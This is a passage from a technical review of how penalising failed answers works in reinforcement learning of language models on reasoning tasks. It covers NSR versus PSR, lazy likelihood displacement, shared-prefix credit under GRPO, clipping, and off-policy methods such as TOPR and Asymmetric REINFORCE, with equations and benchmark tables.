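These results are better evidence for NSR than the larger gains on Qwen, because random rewards made Llama worse at MATH. The 10-point gap between NSR and random rewards is far too big to come from the choice of 500 problems. The gain over the untrained model is less certain, because it amounts to 22 problems and Wu and colleagues report one run per method. They also measured only accuracy, so their Llama runs don't show whether NSR preserves pass@k at large $k$.

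Wu and colleagues conclude that NSR brings no noticeable improvement where a model is weak at the task, and they count Llama as weak at mathematics. Their own mathematics scores for Llama do not fit that conclusion, and the evidence for it comes from the logic puzzles.

### Logic puzzles, where successes are rare

On SynLogic, PSR raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 24.8%, while NSR left it at 1.5%. Llama showed the same contrast. Wu and colleagues found that NSR kept entropy steadier on logic tasks too, but its accuracy there was lower, and varied outputs are of little use when almost all of them are wrong.

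NSR improved Llama's accuracy on Operation from 60.4% to 67.2%, which Wu and colleagues count as a success. But Llama reached 69.2% on the same problems when trained with random rewards and 70.0% with incorrect rewards, so this gain is no evidence that the model learned from its failures.

Part of NSR's poor result on SynLogic may come from how Wu and colleagues implemented it. They used rewards of 1 and 0 and kept DAPO's settings, then removed the successes from the update. A reward of 0 carries no penalty, so the failures must have received their negative weight from the group average. Suppose a problem has a success rate of $P$. The average success then pushes the model along $\nabla P / P$, and the average penalised failure pushes it along $\nabla P / (1-P)$. GRPO's weights for the two sides add up to the same size, which gives

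$$\frac{\text{expected push from failures}}{\text{expected push from successes}} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Failures therefore supply a share $P$ of the expected update, where $P$ is the success rate, and successes supply the rest. Removing the successes eliminates 60% of the expected update when the success rate is 40%, and 98.5% when it is 1.5%. Adam can enlarge a small gradient, but it enlarges the noise too. When successes are rare, removing them shrinks the useful part of the gradient more than it shrinks the noise.

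This could explain why NSR worked for Llama on mathematics and not on logic. The model already solved about a third of the MATH problems but fewer than 1% of the SynLogic puzzles. DAPO also discards groups in which every rollout fails, and these would have been very common early in the SynLogic runs. Zhu and colleagues keep such groups and give every failure a weight of −1, so their version of NSR might do better on these puzzles, though nobody seems to have tried it.

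### Why NSR depends on what the model already knows

Using the full weight would not remove the underlying difficulty. Suppose a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the model gives all 1,000 numbers equal probability. If we treat each answer as a single token, one success raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.999 times the step size. One failure raises it by only 0.001 times the step size, because the penalty lowers the probability of one wrong number and raises the other 999 equally.

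Over 1,000 draws, the model will on average succeed once and fail 999 times, so PSR and NSR give the same total push towards the correct answer, as the equality of their exact gradients implies. But PSR gets its push all at once, and every update it makes is in the right direction. NSR has to accumulate hundreds of tiny pushes, and each update also randomly changes the probabilities of wrong answers. With shared parameters and a limited number of rollouts, these random changes can easily outweigh the tiny pushes.

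If the model has narrowed its options to two answers and gives each a probability of 0.5, a failure raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.5 times the step size, exactly as much as a success does. Penalising a mistake is very informative when the model's next most likely answer is correct, but nearly useless when the model has no good alternative.

The difference between learning from successes and learning from failures is larger for real solutions, which have many steps. A successful response contains a complete sequence of steps that leads to the answer, even if the model found it by luck. A failed response does not show which step went wrong or what should have replaced it. Zhu and colleagues accept that penalising failures depends on the model's prior knowledge. They chose Qwen models for their strong reasoning and recommend Weighted-REINFORCE for models with a strong prior.

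If the model has practically no chance of solving a problem, neither method can teach it the answer. But problems it fails in all eight attempts can still be useful, as the rise in pass@256 in the overtraining experiment suggests. The model may still have some chance of solving them, and penalising its failed answers can increase that chance.

### Questions without a single right answer

*EAPO*, a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, extends the comparison to medical questions that call for a written answer. It trains Qwen3-8B with a reward that combines four scores: whether the response has the required format, how many words it shares with a reference answer, how close it is to that answer in meaning, and how highly a language model rates its reasoning. A response counts as positive if its reward is at least the average for its group and as negative if it is lower, rather than being marked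 right or wrong.

NSR therefore means something different here than in mathematics, where it stops updating on a problem once the model solves it every time. Here, every group with unequal rewards has some responses below the average, and NSR penalises those however good they have become. A response that would have counted as positive early in training can count as negative later because the others have improved.

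Entropy and length behaved as they had in mathematics, but the reward did not. In *EAPO* it rose faster under NSR than under PSR, whereas Tang and colleagues found that reward on the training problems grew more slowly or fell faster under NSR. *EAPO* attributes the quick rise to the denser signal that negative samples provide about what to avoid. The relative labels may contribute, because they guarantee negative samples at every stage. The starting point may matter too. Qwen3-8B can already write a plausible medical answer, and small changes to it can earn partial credit, whereas a mathematics problem gives no credit until the final answer is right.

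The final scores do not have a clear winner. They run from 0 to 1 on two test sets, RJUA and CMD:

| Test set and method | Word overlap | Similarity in meaning | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| RJUA, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| RJUA, PSR | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 |
| RJUA, NSR | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 |
| CMD, GRPO | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| CMD, PSR | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| CMD, NSR | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

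NSR came closest to the reference answers in wording, but the judge rated it lowest on both test sets. On CMD it trailed PSR by 0.239. *EAPO* interprets NSR's higher overlap and similarity as a sign of diversity, but both scores compare a response with one reference answer, so they measure closeness to that answer, not variety. The rise in entropy is more direct evidence of variety, though it does not measure the quality of the additional answers.

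Some of the differences are also too small to rank the methods. A second table in *EAPO* also reports GRPO with equal weights on RJUA, with scores of 0.301 for word overlap and 0.970 for similarity. NSR's similarity score of 0.971 is higher than this GRPO score but lower than the one in the first table.

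## How penalising failed answers can hold back correct ones

Penalising a mistake works best when the model has a good alternative to it. But a failed response usually contains correct work as well as the mistake, and GRPO penalises every token. If a correct response to the same problem contains similar work, the penalty can hold it back too. This is the lazy likelihood displacement (LLD) that Deng and colleagues reported. Formally, it occurs when training that should make a correct response $y^+$ more probable gives

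$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon \geq 0$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the definition covers only falls in probability. A larger value also covers rises that are too small to be useful. The definition does not fix the value, so LLD is a matter of degree. Ren suggests comparing a question's rise with the average rise on the other questions, but by that standard some questions would nearly always count as affected, however well training went.

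Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already studied a similar effect in DPO, where the probability of preferred responses can fall during training, and called it likelihood displacement. Deng and colleagues extended one of the 2024 paper's theorems from pairs of responses to GRPO's groups of responses.

### Measuring the effect one question at a time

Deng and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems. They sampled eight responses to each question and kept only the questions that had both correct and wrong responses. For each of these, they made one GRPO update on that question alone and measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct responses. They then reset the model to its original parameters so that training on one question could not affect the result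 for another.

They repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero, which removes the penalty and leaves only the reward for correct responses. According to Ren, they used an unusually high learning rate to make the trends easier to see, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in an ordinary training step.

With the DeepSeek model, GRPO lowered the probability of the correct responses on many questions. With the two Qwen models, the probability changed only slightly on many questions. Removing the penalty on failed answers led to much larger gains, often several times as large on the worst-affected questions. But on some questions the penalty helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose correct responses gained more probability with it than without it.

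It may seem odd that an update that rewards a correct response can make it less probable. Suppose training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the group's gradient $g = \sum_i A_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$. The changes in log-probability then satisfy

$$\sum_i A_i\, \Delta \log \pi(y_i) \approx \eta\, \lVert g \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The successes and failures in a GRPO group have equal total weight, so the formula guarantees that the average log-probability of the correct responses rises relative to that of the failed ones. Both averages can still fall, as long as the average for the failed responses falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses the model did not sample, and whether the model improves depends on how many of those are correct.

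For the same reason, a larger gain in the probability of the sampled correct responses does not show that the model has improved more. In the earlier three-answer example, rewarding the correct answer A raised A's probability as much as penalising the wrong answer C did, but the reward also lowered the probability of B, the other correct answer. A test that measured only A's probability would rate the two updates equally, although the penalty gave the model a better chance of answering correctly.

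Deng and colleagues also compared accuracy after full training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model always chose the most likely next token.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 20.0 | 39.6 | 7.7 | 24.9 | 19.10 |
| Successes only | 10.0 | 57.5 | 70.6 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 39.84 |
| GRPO | 13.3 | 57.5 | 71.8 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 41.14 |

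Removing the penalty lowered the average by 1.3 points. About half of the drop comes from a single AIME problem, and scores fluctuated during training, so this is weak evidence that the penalty improves accuracy. But it shows that larger gains in the probability of correct responses don't necessarily make a model more accurate.

### How a penalty on one response reaches another

A language model's last layer computes the logits from a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Because the model uses the same layer after every text, changing the layer to make a token less likely after one text also makes that token less likely after other texts with similar hidden states.

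The effect also depends on the prediction errors at the two positions. A prediction error is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary: one minus the token's probability for the token that the response contains, and minus the probability for every other token. Let $e$ and $h$ be the prediction error and hidden state at a position in a correct response, and $e'$ and $h'$ those at a position in a failed one. Through the last layer, penalising the failed response's token changes the log-probability of the correct response's token in proportion to

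$$-\langle e, e' \rangle \, \langle h, h' \rangle$$

Each pair of angle brackets denotes an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is large and positive when the lists are similar.

In the egg problem, suppose the model has written "12 × 3 = 36, and 36" and gives the plus, minus and multiplication signs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A correct response continues with the minus sign, so its prediction error is (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1). A failed response continues with the plus sign, so its prediction error is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). The inner product is −0.44. The penalty reverses the sign, so the correct response's minus sign gains 0.44 times the step size, as in the earlier softmax calculation. (This takes the inner product of the hidden states to be 1.)

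Now suppose the failed response also continues with the minus sign but makes a mistake later. The two prediction errors are then identical, and their inner product is 0.86. The penalty lowers the log-probability of the minus sign by 0.86 times the step size, even though subtracting was correct.

This can happen even when the two responses are worded differently. The failed response might have read "3 boxes hold 36 eggs, so 36" before the minus sign. If the model gave the same probabilities there and the inner product of the hidden states was 0.8, the correct response's minus sign would still lose about 0.69 times the step size.

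Shared tokens matter much less when the model is confident about them. If both responses contain a token with probability 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01, the inner product of the prediction errors is only 0.0002. Most of the interference therefore comes from tokens the model was unsure about. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) likewise finds that LLD in models that use search tools grows when the failed response was improbable or its hidden states resemble those of a correct one.

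### The theorem and how well it predicts LLD

Deng and colleagues add up these products over all pairs of tokens to get a score for each correct response $i$:

$$S_i = a^- \sum_{j\ \text{failed}} \sum_{k,k'} \langle e_{i,k}, e_{j,k'} \rangle \langle h_{i,k}, h_{j,k'} \rangle \;-\; a^+ \sum_{i'\ \text{correct}} \sum_{k,k''} \langle e_{i,k}, e_{i',k''} \rangle \langle h_{i,k}, h_{i',k''} \rangle$$

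Here $k$, $k'$ and $k''$ are token positions, and $a^-$ and $a^+$ are the sizes of the advantages of failed and correct responses. The first sum measures how much the failed responses hold response $i$ back. The second measures how much the correct responses, including response $i$ itself, help it. By the theorem, the higher the score, the less the probability of response $i$ rises, all else being equal. If the score is high enough, the probability can fall.

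The proof assumes that training can freely adjust the hidden state after each piece of text. In a real model, responses also share the layers below the last one, so training on one response can also affect another in ways the score does not capture. The proof also treats gradient steps as infinitely small and leaves out clipping and two terms that depend on the last layer's weights.

The theorem also assumes that all responses begin with different tokens. It therefore excludes responses that share an opening word for word, although a shared opening is the simplest case of correct work in a failed response. The theorem covers spillover between texts that are similar but not identical.

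To test the score, Deng and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring questions were also those where the correct responses gained least. They used 57 AIME questions for the DeepSeek model and 47 MATH questions for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table shows how much the two sets of questions overlapped for each model.

| Length of lists | DeepSeek model | Expected by chance | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Expected by chance |
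|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 50% | 17.5% | 60% | 21.3% |
| 15 questions | 75% | 26.3% | 75% | 31.9% |

The score is clearly better than chance at identifying affected questions, but chance is a weak baseline. The score and the measured change are both sums over tokens, so response length could explain some of the overlap. Ranking the questions by response length alone would have been a useful comparison.

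A high score could mean that the failed responses do much harm, or that the correct responses do little to help each other. Ren's thesis reports the same percentages but describes the score as an average over the tokens of failed responses only. If that description is right, the overlap is more direct evidence that the penalty is responsible.

### Correct steps in failed responses

In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the numbers that are both prime and less than 30, and also odd and greater than zero. The correct answer is 9. The failed response lists all ten primes below 30 correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 when comparing the lists and gives 8.

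Almost everything in this response is correct, and even the final count matches its list. The tokens the score ranks as most harmful to penalise include "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which also appear in the correct solution. GRPO gives them the same negative advantage as the tokens where the list stops too soon.

However, the score measures only whether a token resembles those in correct responses, so a wrong step could also score highly if it looked enough like a correct one.

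Failed responses to other badly affected questions stayed correct for even longer. On a question about the graphs of a quadratic function, the response from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got one of two intersection counts right and the other wrong, and answered 20 instead of 21. A response from the DeepSeek model reached the right answer several times but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space.

When responses share a step word for word, GRPO adds up their advantages on that step. In the egg problem's group, each of the two successes has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six failures has −0.58. If all eight responses begin with "12 × 3 = 36", the advantages on that step cancel. If only one success and four failures contain it, they add up to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.58, and the update makes the correct multiplication less likely.

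Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general rule behind this calculation. GRPO treats a shared opening as if its reward were the average reward of the rollouts that contain it. If $n$ rollouts share an opening, its net weight is

$$n \times \frac{\text{their average reward} - \text{the group's average reward}}{\text{the group's standard deviation}}$$

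The result depends only on whether rollouts with the step succeed more or less often than the group as a whole:

| Successes with the step | Failures with the step | Success rate with the step | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | +1.73 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | −0.58 |
| 1 | 6 | 14% | −1.73 |

Training can therefore make most of the tokens in a successful response less likely. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, only the last token of a successful response gets a positive net weight, because too many unsuccessful responses begin the same way.

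The rule assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights every token equally. The original GRPO averages the loss over each response's tokens, so the weights of a shared step also depend on response length, as *DaGRPO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. If all eight rollouts contain the step and the failures are half as long as the successes, each failure counts double and the step's net weight is negative. If the failures are longer than the successes, the net weight is positive.

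Xie and colleagues argue that when the pushes cancel, the model loses the signal it needs to learn valid patterns. But if a step appears in every rollout, the group contains no evidence about whether it helps, so a net weight of zero seems appropriate. The model presumably already takes that step reliably. A negative net weight is more worrying because it discourages the step.

Under NSR, the successes provide no positive push. If all eight rollouts contain the multiplication, each of the six failures pushes its probability down. The model's confidence in the step is then its main protection. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResRL* that, for this reason, methods that give failures more weight suffer more from this interference.

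### When discouraging a correct step is a mistake

Discouraging a correct step can be the right thing to do. If the model succeeds 20% of the time after "12 × 3 = 36" and more often when it begins another way, it will answer more questions correctly if it begins the other way. The multiplication may be fine, but this model tends to make mistakes after it, and training on the final answer is meant to favour whatever works for the model.

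Penalising failed answers may make the model give up a good method before it learns to complete it. This follows from the objective itself, so it would happen even if the gradient were calculated exactly. The penalty holds back steps that really do help only if something else goes wrong. A small group of sampled answers can give a wrong estimate of a step's value, and an update made in one context can make the step less likely in others where it works well.

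#### Small groups

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and five of the eight contain a step that makes no difference to success. How many of the two successes contain it is then a matter of luck:

| Successes among the five rollouts | Chance | Net weight of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | −2.89 |
| 1 | 53.6% | −0.58 |
| 2 | 35.7% | +1.73 |

The average net weight is zero, as it should be for a step that makes no difference. But GRPO pushes the step down in 64% of these groups, and the less frequent upward pushes are larger. The pushes would balance over many groups, but a training run may visit each problem only a few times.

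Even a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 30% can get a negative net weight. If five of eight rollouts again contain the step, this happens in about 16% of groups. If 40 of 64 rollouts contain it, this happens in only about 2% of groups.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes a related argument about single tokens. It treats a response's advantage as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Each token is weighted by the whole sum, so in a long response its weight depends mostly on what the other tokens contributed. If a token had little effect on the answer, its weight is nearly all noise.

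These calculations show that noise can penalise good steps, but not how much of the measured LLD comes from noise. Sullivan and Koller found that rollouts often share openings in real training, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of 6 and 36 rollouts. Deng and colleagues always used eight rollouts per question. Repeating their one-step test with larger groups would show how much LLD falls as the estimates become more reliable.

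#### Spillover

Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence for spillover. When they removed the penalty from the tokens their score rated most harmful, correct responses gained more than when they removed it from the same number of random tokens. The choice of tokens therefore explains more of the gain than the smaller total penalty does.

This test still does not distinguish spillover from shared wording, because responses in a real group can have identical openings as well as similar passages, and both produce a high score. Removing the penalty only from tokens after a failed response diverges from every correct one could separate the two effects.

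The test also covers only one question at a time, so it cannot detect spillover between questions. Ren's analysis of DPO suggests that this spillover could be important. In DPO, each rejected response only weakly affects an unrelated preferred response, but the effects of many add up over a training run.

Even with spillover, the expected update raises the average success rate on the training problems if it is small enough, because it follows the exact gradient, which accounts for the parameters that all contexts share. But some problems can get worse while others improve. Spillover also makes sampling noise more damaging, because a reasoning step penalised by bad luck in one context can become less likely in many others.

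#### When a fall in probability is harmless

A correct response can also lose probability when the update is working as intended. Suppose that A and B are correct answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and C is a wrong answer with probability 0.3. If each answer is a single token, the exact update changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by +0.132, −0.018 and −0.258 times the step size. A single attempt becomes more likely to succeed, but B becomes less likely and the answers become less varied.

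LLD can even be useful if the goal is to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. A follow-up study, *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much each token in a group raises or lowers the probability of the correct responses. Giving more weight to tokens that raise this probability improved accuracy when the model always chose its most likely token, while giving more weight to tokens that lower it improved pass@k.

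They explain the second result by saying that when the probability of the sampled correct responses rises less, more probability is left for other responses. This fits earlier experiments, in which training on successes alone reduced pass@256. However, their method changes the weights of tokens in both correct and failed responses, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Still, the result suggests that removing LLD altogether could improve single-attempt accuracy but reduce variety.

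### Are nearly correct failures the best ones to learn from?

Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* for training on convincing solutions with subtle errors rather than obviously wrong ones. They say a model soon learns to avoid obvious mistakes but can still learn something from a subtle one. But if the penalty does most harm when a failed response resembles a correct one, training on these solutions may also carry more risk.

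Researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write wrong solutions that look well reasoned. It earned the highest rewards for responses that had the required format, reached a wrong answer and that two other models rated as well reasoned. Its mistakes were mostly incorrect facts, theorems or definitions, whereas ordinary failed answers more often contained errors of logic.

Di and colleagues then used DPO to further train three models that had already gone through GRPO. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected responses were either ordinary failures or the convincing ones. The table gives the average over five mathematics benchmarks and two tests of other knowledge and reasoning. The paper's averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight, so the ones here are recalculated from the individual scores.

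| Model | GRPO only | Then DPO with ordinary failures | Then DPO with convincing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on convincing failures gave better results than training on ordinary ones for all three models, by 0.9 to 5.0 points, but it improved on GRPO alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract claims an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning. That figure matches the difference between the 7-billion-parameter model's printed averages for convincing failures and for a different baseline, fine-tuning on failed solutions after GRPO.

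The gains were also uneven. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO with convincing failures raised the score on the science benchmark ARC from 85.7% to 90.4% but lowered it on GPQA, another science benchmark, from 39.9% to 36.4%. The evidence that convincing failures work better than ordinary ones in DPO is therefore stronger than the evidence that this extra stage of training is worthwhile.

Xie and colleagues take the opposite approach. They ask GPT-4o to score each response in a GRPO group from 1 to 10, then drop failures that score too close to the lowest-scoring success and successes that score too close to the highest-scoring failure. Their full method beat GRPO by 4.7 points on average in mathematics, but it also added solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so the total gain does not show whether dropping the close failures helped.

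The findings on LLD and on convincing failures concern different training methods and measurements, so they do not directly contradict each other. Di and colleagues measured accuracy, while Deng and colleagues' one-step test measured the probability of particular correct responses. The two can move in opposite directions, as the accuracy comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed.

DPO also handles a shared opening differently from GRPO. It pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, so the pushes on any opening words they share cancel exactly. The update then acts only after the two responses diverge, where a nearly correct failure is most informative. In GRPO, the pushes on a shared opening cancel only if rollouts with that opening succeed as often as the group average. Spillover between similar passages can occur in both methods.

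The failures also differ, because Di and colleagues designed their responses to contain a real mistake. Some of the failures that Deng and colleagues linked to LLD had the right answer in the wrong format, or reached it and then ran out of space. Penalising those failures may teach the model to format its answers or finish sooner, but it teaches nothing about mathematics and still weakens the reasoning that led to the right answer. In one experiment, Di and colleagues stopped requiring the model that wrote the rejected solutions to get the answer wrong. DPO with those solutions reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 33.3% to 27.0%, while DPO with solutions that had to be wrong raised it to 34.5%.

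## Clipping, outdated samples and training collapse

A single misdirected penalty does little harm, even if it falls on a correct calculation, but repeatedly penalising the same tokens can make the model stop working. PPO and GRPO guard against this by clipping the importance ratio, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. Clipping limits penalties less than it appears to, and some training methods don't use it.

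### What clipping does to a penalty

With a clip range of 0.2 and an advantage of −1, PPO's objective for a token with ratio $\rho$ simplifies to

$$-\max(\rho,\; 0.8)$$

The penalty stops once the ratio falls below 0.8, because lowering the ratio further doesn't improve the objective. The formula omits the upper limit of 1.2 because that limit applies only to tokens with positive advantages. At an advantage of +1, their objective is $\min(\rho, 1.2)$. The table shows how strongly training pushes on a token's log-probability at different ratios.

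| Importance ratio | Token in a success | Token in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 upwards | None |
| 1 | 1 upwards | 1 downwards |
| 1.5 | None | 1.5 downwards |
| 10 | None | 10 downwards |

It makes sense to set no upper limit on the ratio for tokens from failed responses, because training should bring a token back down if it has become more likely since the model sampled it. But the penalty grows with the ratio. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.10 gets ten times the usual penalty, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Some training programs therefore add a second limit, known as dual clipping, and stop penalising a token when its ratio exceeds a larger value such as 3.

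The lower limit resets with every new batch. Suppose a token that leads to failure has a probability of 0.40. If training makes repeated updates on the batch, the penalty stops once the probability has fallen to 0.32. The next batch comes from the updated model, so the ratio starts again at 1 and the limit falls to 0.256. After ten batches the limit is 0.043, and after twenty it is 0.005. Sampling slows this decline more than clipping does, because a token that the model doesn't sample gets no direct penalty. At a probability of 0.043, the token would appear in only about 30% of groups in which eight rollouts reach that position.

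Clipping also has no effect in the first update on a batch, because every ratio is still 1. Zhu and colleagues split each batch into four groups of problems and update the model on one group at a time. If training goes through the batch only once, each response is used in only one update. Any earlier change in its tokens' ratios comes from updates on other problems, so clipping never limits the effect of the response's own penalty.

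Clipping changes the direction of a batch's update because it removes some tokens' contributions to the sum and keeps others. Zhu and colleagues' claim that clipping preserves the direction of an update is true only for a single token.

Clipping removes mostly rare tokens. Take the confidently wrong model from earlier, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and a step size of 0.1. Two penalties on one of the rare tokens bring its ratio below 0.8, while the most likely token would need more than 50. Penalties on rare tokens lower entropy, so removing them leaves mainly penalties on likely tokens, which raise entropy by spreading probability out. This may explain why Park and colleagues found that clipping penalties raises entropy.

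### Why outdated samples make penalties unstable

Rewarding a token has less and less effect as its probability approaches 1, because the push on its logit, $1-\pi$, shrinks to zero. Penalising a token has no such end point, because its log-probability can fall without limit and the push on its logit grows as the token gets rarer.

If the model generates its own samples, this is offset by how rarely it draws an unlikely token. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in a thousand draws, so the average push on its logit is about 0.001 per draw. Outdated samples remove this protection. Suppose an older version of the model gave the same token a probability of 0.3. The token then appears in about 30% of the old draws, and the average push is about 0.3. That is 300 times as large as with fresh samples, even though the current model already rarely produces the token. Each penalty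 also shifts more probability to the most likely tokens and changes parameters that other responses depend on.

Samples become outdated when researchers reuse a batch or train asynchronously, with some computers generating responses while others update the model. PPO's clipping would stop the penalty in this example because the ratio is far below 0.8, but plain REINFORCE has no clipping and would keep applying it.

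### Fading out the penalty

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trace the instability to the objective itself. If an older model $\mu$ generated the responses, REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 maximises

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{failed}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The second half has no maximum, since training can always improve it by making some failed response even less likely. Their method, TOPR, gives every success its full weight but multiplies the penalty on a failure by

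$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\; 1\right)$$

If the current model gives a failed response a hundredth of its original probability, the response gets a hundredth of the penalty. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this weighting gives the objective an upper bound, and that setting a positive minimum weight on failures would remove the bound. With the bound, lowering the probability of failed responses can't raise the objective without limit, but the model isn't guaranteed to improve.

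The ratio covers the whole response, so the penalty shrinks quickly as the tokens become less likely. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% less likely, the ratio is about 0.018. PPO uses a separate ratio for each token, here 0.98, so it would still penalise all 200 almost in full.

To test TOPR, Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school problems from GSM8K. They then trained the model on these solutions for one pass, without a KL penalty or fresh samples. Under plain REINFORCE, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs were degenerate. TOPR kept improving and reached the best accuracy. Both methods treat successes identically, so the collapse must have come from the weight REINFORCE gives to failures.

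A third run left out the failed answers. It was stable, but its accuracy was substantially lower than TOPR's. Training on failed answers therefore helped, provided that their penalties could fade.

PPO made little progress in the same test. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this to most of the data soon leaving the clip range, where they say the gradient is zero. That claim about the gradient is too broad, because clipping stops an update only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. It still allows penalties on failures with ratios above 1.2 and rewards for successes with ratios below 0.8.

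They also tried ordinary importance weighting, which multiplies every update by the response's ratio without a cap. It performed as well as TOPR when about a third of the data were failures and the software limited the size of each gradient. They then raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened the gradient limit. TOPR still improved on the base model, but ordinary importance weighting made it worse, increasing the share of bad solutions from 12% before training to 31%.

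### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler remedy: they keep plain REINFORCE with an advantage of $r - V$ and lower the baseline $V$, which strengthens the push from successes and weakens the penalty on failures. They prove that training improves on the model that generated the samples as long as $V$ is below that model's expected reward. If $V$ rises above that level, the range of responses the trained model can produce shrinks abruptly, and repeated rounds of training can settle on a poor solution too early.

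The three-answer example shows what happens. An old model gives the correct answers A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the wrong answer C 0.3. With rewards of 1 and 0, its expected reward is 0.7. If training starts from this model and follows the average update on its old samples for as long as it likes, it ends at these probabilities:

| Baseline | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Final probabilities of A, B, C |
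|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.59, 0.24, 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71, 0.29, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.875, 0.125, 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1, 0, 0 |

In an example this small, B disappears even before the baseline reaches the expected reward. The last row shows NSR on outdated samples. With fresh samples, NSR stops once C has disappeared, and B keeps some of its probability. The penalties on C never stop when the samples are outdated. Each penalty raises A's logit more than B's, and eventually B, the other correct answer, disappears too.

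Lowering the baseline also makes training partly imitate the old model, because adding a constant $\delta$ to every advantage adds $\delta \log \pi(y)$ to the objective for every sample, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret Asymmetric REINFORCE this way, and a proposition by Le Roux and colleagues implies the same thing. Some of the stability may therefore come from staying close to the old model.

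Arnal and colleagues tested Asymmetric REINFORCE on bandits and on language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The results supported their conclusion that training on outdated samples should rely more on successes than on failures. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports more mixed results. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO, but GRPO scored higher on AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored 18.5% and Asymmetric REINFORCE 14.2%.

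Le Roux and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about the best balance between successes and failures. On both GSM8K and MATH, TOPR was most accurate when successes made up 10 to 20% of the total weight. If half the samples are correct and the rewards are +1 and −1, a baseline of 0.8 would give successes a 10% share, because each success has a weight of 0.2 and each failure −1.8. The two findings are compatible because TOPR's penalties fade, which lets it use many failures, while Asymmetric REINFORCE has no such mechanism and has to keep the penalties small from the start.

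### Changing the clip limits and the ratios

Two methods from late 2025 keep PPO's ratio but use it differently for successes and failures. *BAPO* (2025) adjusts the clip limits during training, raising both in small steps until tokens with positive advantages supply a chosen share of the loss. Suppose a token had probability 0.40 when the model sampled it. If the lower limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a penalty stops lowering that probability at 0.36 instead of 0.32. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.4 lets a reward increase it to 0.56 instead of 0.48. These changes are meant to keep penalties from dominating the update and entropy from collapsing. Based on Park and colleagues' results, both should raise entropy.

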